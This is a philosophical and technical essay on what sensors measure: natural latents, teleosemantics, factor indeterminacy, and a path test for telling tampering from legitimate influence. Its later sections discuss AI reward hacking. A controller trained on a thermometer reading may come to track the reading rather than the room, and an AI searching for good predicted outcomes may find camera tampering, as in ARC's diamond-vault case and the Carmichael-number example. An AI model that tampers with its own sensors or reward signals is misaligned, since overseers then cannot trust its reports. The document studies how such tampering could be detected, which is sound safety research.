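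In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004), Usher suggests a way to keep such base rates out. To decide which of several objects a state represents, we should compare how likely the state is given each object, instead of how often they occur together. For the gauge, a reading above 2 is 50 per cent likely given a strain of 2 units and 19 per cent likely given a temperature of 2 units, both in the laboratory and on the bridge, so by this test it represents strain in both places. But the same reading is 81 per cent likely given a temperature of 6 units. Strain and temperature have no common unit, so someone has to decide how big a temperature change to compare with a strain of 2 units. If we compare changes that are equally unusual for the place, 2 units of strain correspond to 2 units of temperature in the laboratory and 6 on the bridge, and the answer again changes from strain in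 the laboratory to temperature on the bridge.

The flip is partly defensible. Eliasmith distinguishes an observer's perspective from an animal's. An observer presents a known stimulus and records the response, as an engineer does when calibrating a gauge with known loads. An animal has only the response and must work out what probably caused it. Someone who has only the gauge's reading is in the animal's position, and on the bridge a high reading is better evidence of a hot day than of a heavy lorry. Still, it would be strange if what an instrument measures changed whenever the weather became more variable. Observers could avoid this by agreeing on a reference range of conditions, as they could for the temperature of a room, and the rule would then give one answer for each range.

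Usher's full theory also says that a state represents an object only if no other state is better evidence of that object. Artiga and Sebastián object that two parts of the brain, one for vision and one for hearing, could then never both represent the path of the same moving object. We would have to drop the condition for sensors for a similar reason. It implies that if two thermometers hung in one room, only the more accurate one would measure the room's temperature.

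Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, argues that parts of cognitive neuroscience already rely on a version of the information rule that he calls maxMI. Under maxMI, a representation's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. Heemskerk uses functions to restrict the candidates to items that could help explain a cognitive capacity, such as recognising faces. These functions depend on which capacity a scientist is trying to explain, not on evolutionary history. A purpose-free account would have to use naturalness to restrict the candidates instead.

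### Why strain and not a mixture

Excluding the mixture because engineers have no name for it would make the anchor depend on observers. Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, describes a similar problem in theories of mental content. People recognise gold more reliably in good light, so a theory that maximises correlation will always assign their concept the content gold-in-good-light rather than gold. Ryder calls it ad hoc to rule out such candidates for not fitting the way we divide up the world, because the theory is supposed to help explain why we divide it up that way.

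The theorems about natural latents don't exclude mixtures either. Any patch of a rotating gear reveals the gear's speed and temperature, and so every mixture of the two. Speed and temperature together contain the same information as temperature and a mixture, so if one pair is a natural latent, the other is too. Jenner and colleagues point out that the mathematics defines the redundant information only as a whole, and that no result shows it consists of separate pieces. They don't expect the pieces to have perfectly sharp boundaries. Observers with different values or environments might use slightly different versions of a concept, and the natural abstraction hypothesis requires only that distinct concepts don't blend into each other.

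Including more of the surroundings can separate the quantities. Suppose our observables also include the air around the steel beam and the weights resting on it. Of the two quantities, the air reveals only the temperature and the weights reveal only the strain. In Eisenstat's theory of condensation, the temperature would then attach to the air and both halves of the beam, and the strain to the weights and both halves. The mixture couldn't replace either one, because neither the air nor the weights reveal it.

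If we add only the air, temperature still stands out, but once an observer has recorded it, strain and the mixture describe what remains equally well. Whether strain counts as a separate quantity therefore depends on how much of the surroundings the observer includes.

Philosophers of language have also argued that facts about the world make some candidates better than others. Hilary Putnam pointed out that, for almost any consistent theory, some assignment of things to its words makes it true, so it is hard to see how use alone could settle what the words refer to. In papers from 1983 and 1984, David Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others, and that when a word's use fits several properties, the word refers to the more natural one. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Any other property is less natural the longer its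 definition in terms of these.

Lewis's ranking places strain above the mixture S + 0.5T, which the theorems about natural latents can't do. A definition of the mixture has to include definitions of both strain and temperature, so strain is more natural. But the ranking doesn't clearly place strain above temperature, so it wouldn't prevent the flip on the bridge.

The main objection is that naturalness could override what a word or an instrument plainly tracks. A wet-bulb thermometer has a damp cloth around its bulb. Evaporation cools the bulb more in dry air, so the reading depends on both temperature and humidity. Meteorologists want this combination because it shows how well sweating can cool a body. If we always took an instrument to measure the simpler quantity, a wet-bulb thermometer would be a poor instrument for measuring air temperature.

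Lewis replied, in the case of words, that we have to balance a candidate's naturalness against how well it fits people's use. For a sensor, we could balance naturalness against the number of shared bits, and the wet-bulb reading would share far more bits with the mixture than with temperature alone. But the strain gauge also shares 0.5 bits more with its mixture than with strain. Lewis didn't specify how much fit makes up for a given loss of naturalness, and without that we can't accept the wet-bulb mixture and reject the gauge's.

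A better reason to treat the wet bulb and the strain gauge differently is that sweating skin and the water in a cooling tower respond to heat and humidity in much the same combination as the wet bulb. The 0.5 in the gauge's formula comes from the metal in its foil, and little else depends on strain and temperature in that proportion. We may therefore have to look beyond a single sensor to tell whether a mixture is natural.

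### What several sensors have in common

A *common-cause rule* would match a reading to whatever explains its agreement with other sensors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical AI safety research, works through a simple case in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at each step by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Scientists who don't know the rule have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.1 per cent of 0.1 per cent of steps, or 0.0001 per cent. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01 per cent of steps, a hundred times as often.

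The pattern comes from gliders. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so it covers the 25 cells between the sensors in 100 steps. The scientists don't know any of this, but they train a model to predict the readings. ARC supposes that the model predicts them by filling a grid at random, with 10 per cent of cells alive, and simulating the steps that follow. The aim is to find the glider inside the model by looking for the reason the two readings are correlated.

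If every cell is treated as independent, there is no connection between A and B, so the next step is to allow for gliders in the random starting grid. The probability that five particular cells are all alive is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. Multiplying this by the four shapes a glider goes through as it moves gives roughly ARC's figure of 0.004 per cent per cell. A glider that crosses A will also cross B if nothing blocks its path. ARC therefore estimates that the pattern occurs in about 0.004 per cent of steps, which is forty times the rate expected by chance but less than half the observed rate. The estimate is deliberately crude and leaves out gliders that form later.

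The scientists can check whether this explanation applies to a particular case by checking that the five cells appeared and their path was clear. If one glider crossed A and a different one happened to cross B 100 steps later, the readings would be the same, but the explanation wouldn't apply. Other causes might also account for a tiny share of the correlation. In ARC's hypothetical example, another pattern, the acorn, accounts for 0.01 per cent of it and gliders for the rest. If the scientists require an explanation to cover only 99.9 per cent of the correlation, they can leave acorns out. ARC's current approach turns this check into a form of anomaly detection.

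An explanation of the correlation also includes where gliders come from. If it begins with five cells in the random starting grid, it doesn't cover gliders from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing them, even though these gliders cross both sensors in the usual way. ARC suggests looking for the *latest* common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider itself, however it arose. ARC isn't sure this will work, partly because it isn't clear what it means to explain a correlation in a single case.

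The difference matters for ordinary sensors. In an appendix about strawberries, ARC concludes that an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry wouldn't count as one, since its colour, shape and flavour go together because of a copying machine rather than for the usual reason. ARC came to think that this was the right result. It would be the wrong result for a thermometer, because air warmed by a new kind of heater is still warm. A natural latent that depends only on the present state of the air, or of the strawberry, is the same however that state came about.

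Ryder's theory proposes how a brain could find common causes without anyone specifying them. It concerns pyramidal cells, the most common nerve cells in the cerebral cortex. Each has several main dendrites, branches that receive signals from other cells. According to the theory, each dendrite adjusts its connections until all the dendrites contribute equally to the cell's output. Suppose that one dendrite receives signals about beaks and green balls, and another about feathers and whistles. Green balls and whistles are unrelated, so their signals don't help the dendrites match, and their connections fade. Beaks and feathers occur together, so their connections grow stronger. The cell comes to respond to birds, whose shared ancestry explains why beaks and feathers go together.

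Ryder calls birds a *source of correlation*. The correlations can be more complicated. If one dendrite responds to an image of either a bird or George Washington, but not both, and another responds to things that are both round and silvery, the source of the correlation between them is the American quarter. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* presents the same theory, using the term "sources of mutual information" and extending it to individuals and manufactured objects. The properties of water cluster because of its chemical structure, and those of screwdrivers partly because of their function.

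Ryder nevertheless relies on biological purpose. His cell represents birds because evolution designed such cells to correspond to sources of correlation. Likewise, he says a tyre gauge carries information about pressure, temperature and volume but represents only pressure, because that is what it is supposed to carry information about. In his 2004 comment, Usher argues that this appeal to function is unnecessary. With different initial connections, the same cell might have come to respond to some other kind of thing and been just as useful for prediction, so its usefulness can't be what makes it represent birds in particular. If Usher is right, a common-cause rule doesn't need purpose.

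Usher would decide what the cell represents by what it responds to now, whereas Ryder looks to the source that explains how the cell came to be tuned. These can differ. Usher cites an experiment in which some monkey neurons first responded to cats and then, after the task changed, to animals with long legs. Similarly, if the glue under a strain gauge fails, the foil no longer stretches with the beam, and the reading depends only on temperature. Most engineers would call this a broken strain gauge, which fits its history, although going by its present behaviour it is a working thermometer. A rule based only on present correlations makes it hard to describe a sensor as broken, while a rule based on history has to specify which part of the past counts.

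The common-cause rule does well on the strain gauge if we choose the second sensor carefully. Suppose we mount another gauge beside it, made of an alloy whose resistance doesn't change with temperature. Its reading is S plus its own independent noise of variance 0.25. Strain is then the only thing that affects both readings, which share 0.55 bits of information. If the variance of the temperature rises to 9, they share only 0.19 bits, but strain is still the only thing that affects both, so the rule's answer no longer depends on how much the temperature varies.

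The rule's answer changes with the companion. If we pair the gauge with a thermometer that reads T plus the same amount of noise, the readings share 0.10 bits, all because of temperature. If we pair it with an identical gauge, the readings share 0.86 bits, all accounted for by the mixture S + 0.5T. A row of identical gauges will therefore agree very well, but their agreement is no evidence that they measure strain. We could avoid choosing a companion by considering everything on the bridge that responds to load or heat, but the rule would then return both strain and temperature.

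## When one sensor tracks several natural quantities

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and everyone agrees on the natural summaries of a bridge or a room, a single reading can depend on several of them. A strain gauge, for example, can track both load and heat. The quantities may be successive links in one causal chain, unrelated quantities that act on the same device, or one quantity at several levels of detail. Stich's list for the laboratory rat mixes these cases. The closed switch and the light are links in a chain, whereas Rat Chow and food are the same pellets described more or less precisely. Separating the cases helps because a reply that works for one can fail for another.

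### Chains, side effects and levels of detail

In the living room, heat passes from the room's air to the thin layer of air beside the wall, and from there to the thermometer's bulb. Suppose the room's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C over the winter. The difference between the layer's temperature and the room's has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the difference between the bulb's and the layer's has one of 0.2 °C, and the error in reading the scale has one of 0.1 °C. If all four quantities are independent and normally distributed, the reading shares 4.4 bits of information with the bulb's temperature, 3.2 bits with the layer's and 1.9 bits with the room's.

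A chain like this can only lose information, so the information rule, which picks the quantity with the most shared bits, never ranks the room's temperature above the bulb's. Naturalness doesn't distinguish the two either. Any drop of alcohol in the bulb reveals the bulb's temperature, just as any patch of air reveals the room's, so each temperature is a natural summary of its own system.

A microphone shows how unrelated quantities can act side by side. It turns air pressure into a voltage by means of a thin diaphragm. For ordinary sounds the voltage V is nearly proportional to the pressure p, but a better approximation is

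V = ap + bp²,

where b is small. Suppose the air carries two tones, at 25 and 26 kHz, both too high for people to hear. Squaring the sum of two tones produces, among other things, a tone at the difference between their frequencies, which here is 1 kHz. The recording then contains an audible whistle, although nobody in the room heard one. Some of the tiny silicon microphones in phones respond to ultrasound in this way.

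The microphone's output therefore tracks both speech and ultrasound, which need not share a cause. Most engineers would call the whistle an artefact, but physics doesn't determine which sound is the signal. Bat detectors do something similar on purpose. They combine a bat's ultrasonic call with a steady tone inside the device and play a sound at the difference between the two frequencies.

In the third case, a reading tracks one thing at several nested levels of detail. When a traffic camera's software labels a passing car as a sedan, the label also indicates that the car is a light vehicle, a vehicle and an object. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, imagine two such systems at one intersection, made by different manufacturers. System A has a single label for cars, while System B distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The most detailed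 set of labels that can always be derived from either system's output alone is light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person.

This is the mildest of the three cases, because a natural latent is the largest piece of information that all the observables reveal. That settles the level for the two systems together, but not for System B alone. If System B's software confuses sedans with SUVs a third of the time but never mistakes a car for a lorry, the level it measures depends on how much error we tolerate. Labelling an SUV as a sedan gets the type of car wrong but the weight class right.

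### The measuring process as a rival

Whatever the sensor, the process that collects its data is another candidate for what it measures. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers training an AI system on data about what people want. The process that collects the data is at best a proxy for what people want, so the data may be consistent with both people's values and the collection process, including its quirks. With enough good data, the collection process will fit better because it produced the data.

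Wentworth hoped that a system might still learn the intended natural abstraction. Suppose one system has learned to predict the world without any labels, and has formed a simple internal representation of human values in the process. A second system, trained on data about what people want, could do well by using that representation instead of working out how someone collected the data. But the data would have to be good enough to point to values and too noisy to reveal the collection process, and Wentworth acknowledged that there might be no level of quality that meets both conditions. He thought it about 70 per cent likely that a broad class of predictive systems would represent values simply and, if they did, 10 to 20 per cent likely that the rest of the plan would work.

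A thermometer on a sunny wall is an example of how the window can narrow. Suppose the reading is the room's temperature plus an effect of sunlight plus random error, with standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 1 °C. A learner that has separate records of the temperature and the sunlight can explain the readings by a constant, by the temperature, or by the temperature and the sunlight together. It chooses the explanation that gives the shortest total description, counting both the explanation and the remaining errors. Suppose also that including the temperature adds 10 bits to the explanation and including the sunlight adds another 20.

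Modeling the temperature saves an average of 1.04 bits per reading, and modeling the sunlight as well saves another 0.16. The temperature alone is therefore the best explanation from the 10th reading to the 124th, after which the temperature and sunlight together are better. If a better thermometer reduces the random error to 0.1 °C, the temperature alone is best only from the 5th reading to the 8th. The combined explanation becomes the best one sooner with a more precise instrument because the readings reveal more about how the instrument works.

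The reading is itself a natural latent over the display and the computer log, so we can't exclude the measuring process by calling it unnatural. A definition could instead require that observers be able to recover the measured quantity from parts of the world the instrument doesn't touch. This would exclude the reading, and probably the temperature of the bulb, without mentioning anyone's purpose, but it wouldn't exclude sunlight on the wall. Someone would also have to decide where the instrument ends.

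### Adding more sensors

Before he worked on natural latents, Wentworth was a data scientist at a startup that tested changes to its sign-up pages by counting how many visitors clicked through. Some changes moved the count by about 10 per cent. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), Wentworth recalls that he noticed an oddity in the daily figures and checked the server's log files. He found that a delay of only 300 milliseconds cut click-through by 30 per cent, and that delays of several seconds cut it by more than 80 per cent.

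Some of the biggest effects in the earlier tests had come from these delays. For example, swapping two screens put an extra screen in front of the slow one and hid the wait. The company had taken such results to show which screen's content visitors cared about more. The click count alone couldn't separate interest from delay because it depended on both, but the server logs made this possible by recording the delay directly.

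One source of data is often not enough to determine the hidden quantities behind it. Suppose a device has two outputs that depend on two hidden quantities, A and B, which are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. The combinations (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution as A and B, so no number of readings will show which pair is the real one. When the outputs are nonlinear functions of the hidden quantities, the problem extends to other distributions too. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), a set of notes on separating mixed signals, says that extra structure is then needed to make the hidden quantities identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to relabelling.

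More sensors can supply that structure. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats each source of data as a view that may depend on only some of the hidden quantities. An X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test are three partial views of one patient. Yao and colleagues prove that whatever a set of views has in common is identifiable, up to a smooth relabelling.

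Their method trains one network for each view. The networks score well if their outputs for the same event agree and if those outputs spread evenly over the available range. Requiring agreement keeps the outputs from depending on anything that affects only one view. The even spread stops the networks from agreeing on a constant or discarding part of what the views share.

The answer depends on which views one compares. The main example of Yao and colleagues has six hidden quantities and four views, each missing a different quantity. All four views share quantities 1 and 2, and the first three also share quantity 3. But no combination of views separates quantity 1 from quantity 2, because every view depends on both. Condensation merges quantities in the same situation. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) gives conditions under which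 even individual quantities are identifiable, without labels or experiments that intervene on the system.

Extra sensors help with all three forms of multiple tracking. A second thermometer on the opposite wall has its own bulb and its own layer of air, so it shares only the room's temperature with the first. A second microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound shares only the speech, and a second traffic system fixes the level of detail. But the choice of second sensor matters here too. Two thermometers on the same hook also share the layer of air by the wall, while one in the flat next door may share little with the first except the weather.

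Comparing sensors also has an advantage over counting bits because it can detect a shared signal even when that signal is weak. Karakasis and Saad describe two mobile-phone base stations. Callers near the boundary between them reach both stations, but their signals are much weaker than those of callers close to either station. Canonical correlation analysis looks for the combinations of one station's signals that correlate best with combinations of the other's. It can pick out the callers near the boundary because only they reach both stations. A well-chosen second sensor alongside the strain gauge had the same advantage.

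Karakasis and Saad also prove a counterpart of the uniqueness theorem for natural latents. Its two conditions come from older work. Peter Gács and János Körner asked in 1973 what can be computed from either of two variables alone, and Aaron Wyner asked in 1975 how much information is needed to explain the dependence between them.

The requirement that each view determine the shared quantity is demanding. Karakasis and Saad know of no theory for the case where a quantity can be determined only from several views together. The guarantee of Yao and colleagues has an even stronger requirement, that each view preserve all the hidden quantities that affect it. A video or a brain scan might come close to meeting it, but a strain gauge can't, because it produces one number from two quantities. Adding another sensor doesn't help if that sensor doesn't respond to the quantity in question. As *Provable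 Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) notes, a shared component that has no effect on a view can't be observed from that view.

Sensors that share a flaw will make the same error. Two thermometers on the same sunny wall both read higher when the sun comes out, and comparing them only makes the sun's effect look more real. According to Karakasis and Saad, none of the methods they survey can distinguish the factor of interest from another variable that the views share, such as one introduced by how people collected the data. So even when several instruments agree, their agreement may reflect the measuring process rather than the quantity of interest.

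Using sensors that work on different physical principles makes shared flaws less likely. Sunlight won't affect an electrical thermometer in the shade the way it affects a glass one in the window. But this assumes we already count the sunlight's effect as a flaw, and the gardener would say the two thermometers on the sunny wall were right to agree.

### How much room the readings leave

Even when noisy readings have only one shared cause and no shared flaw, they don't determine that cause exactly. Psychologists have a measure of how uncertain the cause remains. It comes from factor analysis, which they use to explain scores on different tests by a common factor such as general intelligence.

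Take p sensors whose readings each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of λ with a common factor F, also of variance 1. Their errors are independent. The best estimate of F from the readings, E, is proportional to their sum, and the share of F's variance that it accounts for is

ρ² = pλ² / (1 + (p − 1)λ²).

The factor can be written as F = E + U, where U is the part that the readings don't reveal. Now consider F* = E − U. It has the same variance as F and the same correlation with every reading, so it explains the correlations among the readings equally well. Since E has variance ρ² and U has variance 1 − ρ², the correlation between the two factors is

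ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

This is the lowest correlation that two equally good factors can have. With λ = 0.7, it is −0.02 for one sensor, 0.48 for three and 0.90 for twenty. Two quantities that fit a single sensor's reading equally well can therefore be almost uncorrelated. Raising the minimum to 0.99 would take 208 sensors with λ = 0.7. Better sensors are more effective than extra ones, since three with λ = 0.95 give 0.93.

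The Personality Project's help pages for its statistical software describe the problem as almost a century old and rarely reported. They quote Waller (2023), who says that a researcher can construct infinitely many sets of factor scores that fit such a model perfectly. *Factor indeterminacy in generalizability theory* (1986) shows that the ambiguity depends on the data's reliability, and that the minimum correlation is a lower-bound estimate of that reliability.

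This is less of a problem for a room than it sounds. The rival factor F* equals twice the sensors' estimate minus the true temperature, and we have no reason to expect anything in the air to behave like that. A cubic centimetre of air also determines the temperature far more precisely than any wall thermometer does, so ρ² is very close to 1 if we use patches of air as the observables. The ambiguity comes from the sensors, and it matters more for quantities such as intelligence or a website's "user satisfaction", where test scores or clicks may be all we have.

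### Functions from evolution and learning

Biological function is another basis for choosing among candidates. In teleological theories of content, what an animal's internal state represents depends on that state's function, which depends on why evolution or learning preserved it. Dretske's account of learned functions is one such theory. A purpose-free account could include evolved functions, since natural selection involves no designer or user who wants anything.

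These theories deal fairly well with chains. A state in a frog's brain makes its tongue snap at a passing fly. The state depends most directly on a pattern of light on the frog's retina, but we usually say it represents something in front of the frog. The philosopher Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog uses this state. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food to catch, so she concludes that the state represents food rather than the pattern of light.

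Karen Neander, another philosopher, looks at what evolution selected the visual system to respond to. In her main example, a toad's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to small moving objects, not the other way around, so she concludes that the signal represents the object. She excludes causes further back, such as a fly's parents, because the system has no function of responding to them.

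Both philosophers hold that the animal represents something beyond its retina, but they describe that thing differently. Millikan's frog represents food, and Neander's toad represents something small and moving in a certain way. Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't decide between such descriptions. If nearly all the small dark moving things around a pond were edible flies, a frog that snapped at small dark things would have eaten just as well as one that snapped at flies. Selection history can therefore settle which link in the causal chain the animal represents, but not which description of that link is the right one.

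Manolo Martínez has argued that natural kinds can reduce this indeterminacy. He treats a kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, as common ancestry keeps together the size, movement and nutritional value of flies. If the content has to be such a cluster, it can't be an arbitrary mixture such as "flies or lead pellets". This requirement helps less when the candidates are nested, because flies, insects and animals are all natural kinds. It doesn't help much with our thermometer either, since the temperature of the bulb is as natural a quantity as the temperature of the room.

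For artificial sensors, appealing to function also brings back people's purposes. Manufacturers keep making a thermometer design because customers want to know how warm their rooms are. For a trained neural network, the relevant history is its training, and someone chose what to reward. If developers reward a heating controller according to a thermometer's readings, training reinforces whatever happens inside the controller because the reading rose. Warming the room was one way to raise it. As long as the room's temperature and the reading always rose together during training, it is hard to conclude from a theory of learned function that the controller's internal states concern the room. If anything, the theory gives more support to the view that they concern the reading, because the reward was calculated from it.

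### A short list and a choice

None of these replies rules out every rival, which suggests a mixed view in which nature limits the candidates to a short list and purpose determines which one applies. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that people do something like this with language. Babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of identifying possible referents before they hear the word. An adult who points at a dog and says "dog" only has to help the child choose among a few candidates.

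*Alignment By Default* describes the same division of labour. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but nothing in it marks which parts are trees. Someone still has to point to them. If trees are a natural abstraction, many systems will have a simple internal representation of them, which makes them easy to point to.

The number of bits needed to pick out one candidate measures how easy the choice is. Suppose the eight candidates for the wall thermometer are the temperatures of the bulb, the air by the wall, the room, the wall itself and the outdoor air, along with the sunlight on the wall, the radiator's output and the thermometer's reading. Choosing one of the eight takes three bits, the same as answering three yes-or-no questions. If any weighted mixture of them were allowed, with weights between −1 and 1 to two decimal places, each weight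 would have 201 possible values. Specifying a mixture would then take about 61 bits, some 58 more than choosing from the list.

The remaining three bits matter because the householder and the gardener can own identical thermometers, agree on the whole list and still choose different entries. If an observer-independent anchor has to determine *the* measured quantity without anyone's help, the mixed view doesn't provide one. The mixed view is close to the usual account of measurement, except that the candidates have to be natural summaries, which rules out most of the mixtures and other contrived quantities that the reading also depends on.

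Limiting the developer to a fixed list of quantities could help an inspector. With eight freely adjustable weights, a developer could construct a mixture that matched any eight readings exactly, however suspicious they looked. With a fixed list, the developer can only switch to another entry, and the inspector can prevent that by asking for the choice in advance. The inspector would need to know which of the eight quantities the sensor was for, but wouldn't need a full account of what the developer wanted.

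All this depends on the list being short, which nobody has shown in general. In the experiments on neural networks, some features reappeared reliably from one training run to the next and others didn't. In the living room, the temperature may change gradually between the bulb and the middle of the room, so the number of links in the chain depends on how finely someone divides the air. A tolerance for error would group most of these links together, but someone has to set it. The list would also need to be the same for everyone, and two reasonable divisions can produce different lists, as in the earlier example of the two engineers with a layered room.

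For an unlabelled instrument from a shipwreck, the mixed view gives only a list of the natural quantities the instrument tracks. A historian could heat the instrument, press it and shine a light on it, and might conclude that it responds to temperature and air pressure and little else. To find out which of the two it measured, the historian would have to know what the sailors used it for.

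## Whether the anchor separates tampering from legitimate influence

Once someone has chosen a quantity from the list, they can use it to test for tampering. Under this *path test*, an influence on a reading is legitimate if it acts through the measured quantity, and it is tampering if it changes the reading by another path. If a thermometer is measuring the air temperature in a room, turning up the radiator is a legitimate influence because it raises the reading by warming the air. Holding a match under the bulb is tampering because it raises the reading without warming the room. Unlike the definition Roger and colleagues use, the path test doesn't refer to anyone's desired outcome.

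If R is the reading, Q the measured quantity and A an action, the action is legitimate if

I(R; A | Q) = 0.

In other words, someone who knows Q learns nothing more about the reading from hearing that A happened. This is the mediation condition again, with an action in place of one of the observables. It makes "legitimate" a narrow term, because heating the room by burning the furniture passes the test.

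### Five ways to change a reading

The table applies the test to four actions on a thermometer and one on a camera that watches a vault.

| Action | If the room's temperature or the vault's contents are measured | If the bulb's temperature or the light at the lens is measured | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating the room | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Warming only the bulb | Tampering | Legitimate | Tampering |
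| Moving the thermometer to the kitchen | Tampering | Legitimate | Depends on who knows |
| Recalibrating the thermometer | Tampering | Tampering | Legitimate if honest |
| Holding a picture before the camera | Tampering | Legitimate | Tampering |

If the measured quantity is the bulb's temperature or the light at the lens, almost nothing counts as tampering. A camera with a photograph in front of it still accurately records the light at its lens. We can exclude both quantities by again requiring that observers can recover the measured quantity from parts of the world the instrument doesn't touch. The test then agrees with ordinary judgement about the radiator, the match and the picture.

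Moving the thermometer from the living room to the kitchen is a less clear case of tampering. Its reading changes although the living room's temperature doesn't, but a cook who moves it to find out how warm the kitchen is has done nothing wrong. It seems better to say that the thermometer now measures the kitchen's temperature. The move misleads only people who think the thermometer is still in its old place, such as an inspector who doesn't know that the landlord has just hung it above the radiator. Whether a move counts as tampering then depends on what people know about the instrument, though not on what they want from it.

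The test fails most clearly on recalibration. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high and a technician slides the scale to correct it, the reading changes while every temperature in the room stays the same, so the test counts the correction as tampering. We could repair the test by counting an influence along another path as tampering only if it reduces the information the reading shares with the measured quantity. Taking the thermometer off a sunny wall would then be acceptable, because with the figures used earlier for such a wall, it raises the information shared with the room's temperature from 1.04 to 1.16 bits. Sliding the scale would also be acceptable, because it leaves the shared information unchanged.

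Unfortunately, a landlord who slides a correct thermometer scale by 2 degrees also preserves the information in its reading, at least for anyone who knows about the shift. People learn less from the reading if he keeps the shift secret. Suppose the room is equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 16 to 23 °C, and the thermometer is otherwise perfect. Someone who knows where the scale is gets 3 bits of information about the temperature from the reading. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the scale has or hasn't moved gets only 2.25. An honest technician avoids this loss by writing the correction on a label.

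### Looking for the effects of a real change

An inspector often sees only the reading and has to work out which path led to it. To do this, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, treat a variable's true value and its recorded value separately. A change in the true value affects whatever depends on it, whereas a recording error affects only the recorded value. If a living room has really warmed up, the butter softens and the radiator valve closes. If the reading rises but the butter stays hard, one fault in the thermometer is a simpler explanation than several coincidences elsewhere. The researchers designed their program to favor explanations with fewer faults.

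The researchers tried the program on records of New York taxi rides. One record gave an impossible distance of 9.4 miles for a 12-second ride. The fare and coordinates fitted a very short ride, so the program classified the distance as a recording error. Another ride covered no distance in 45 seconds and cost $220, but the tip and total were consistent with that fare. The program therefore classified the fare itself as unusual, and the researchers suspect fraud. Like the burning furniture, a fraudulent fare can pass the path test, because the record correctly shows what the passenger paid.

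When no other recorded variable depends on the measured quantity, no amount of data can distinguish a real change from a recording error. This is true of a room where the only instrument is a thermometer. The method also assumes that the recorded value has no effects. A thermostat breaks this assumption, because warming its sensor with a match turns off the heating and cools the room. An AI system that developers train on its readings also breaks it, because the readings change what the system does next.

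### The usual reason for a reading

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoids intent in a different way. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes an AI model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) When the model predicts pictures of a diamond, ARC wants to know whether that is because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras.

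ARC would start with cases in which the diamond appears safe and is safe, and look for an explanation of why the model predicts pictures of a safe diamond. The explanation is roughly that the cameras pick up light that has bounced off a stable arrangement of atoms. A program would then check whether the same explanation applies to each new prediction. If a robber replaces the diamond with a convincing fake between two frames of video, the pictures stay the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. The program would flag this case as a *mechanistic anomaly*, an output that came about in an unusual way. Suhr and colleagues use the same term in almost the opposite sense, for a real change in the world rather than a recording error.

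The path test and ARC's proposal treat novelty differently. A new kind of heater passes the path test, but a detector of unusual mechanisms might flag it. ARC recognises that if nobody tries to rob the vault in the original cases, the program may be as likely to flag a clever new defence as a tampered camera.

ARC's suggested remedy is to add a pressure plate under the diamond and look for where the causes of the two readings meet. If the diamond is safe, its presence produces both readings, whether no robber came or a clever defence stopped one. A robber who fakes both readings has to produce them by separate routes that bypass the diamond. Looking for this common cause is close to looking for a natural latent of the two readings. ARC doesn't think the problem can be fixed with only one sensor, because the "normal reason" for its reading can't be narrowed down to one part of the causal path.

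### Numbers that pass for primes

Paul Christiano, whose ideas are the basis of ARC's research, worried that two mechanisms might be different and yet impossible to tell apart efficiently. His hard case involves the Fermat test, which checks whether a number n is prime. The test raises a smaller number a to the nth power and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2. For n = 9 and a = 2, 2⁹ is 512, which leaves 8, so 9 isn't prime.

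A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. One is 1,729, or 7 × 13 × 19. It passes because 1,728 is divisible by 6, 12 and 18, each of which is one less than one of those factors. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so someone who tries numbers at random will rarely be fooled. But if a program uses the test to look for a prime above 1,000 that is a multiple of 7, it will return 1,729, since no such prime exists. In the same way, an AI that searches for actions with good-looking predicted results may find tampering if real success is hard to achieve. If its predictor works like the Fermat test, there may be nothing inside the predictor that distinguishes tampering from real success.

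The natural-latent account has a different problem with this example. Suppose the observables are two batches of 20 Fermat tests on the same unknown number, and each batch reports only whether the number passed every time. Either batch is nearly always enough to tell whether the number is in the combined group of primes and Carmichael numbers, but neither shows which of the two it is. The natural latent is therefore membership of the combined group. If the test measures that, 1,729 is a correct positive and there has been no tampering. Stich's birds are in the same position with monarchs and viceroys. Separating primes from Carmichael numbers would require another observable, such as the result of trying to factor the number.

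Mathematicians now have efficient tests that Carmichael numbers don't pass. Christiano also knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method could tell apart. But mathematicians had used Fermat's idea for a long time before they found the better tests in the 1970s, and he saw no automatic way to get from Fermat's idea to those tests. He thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

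### Who decides what is normal

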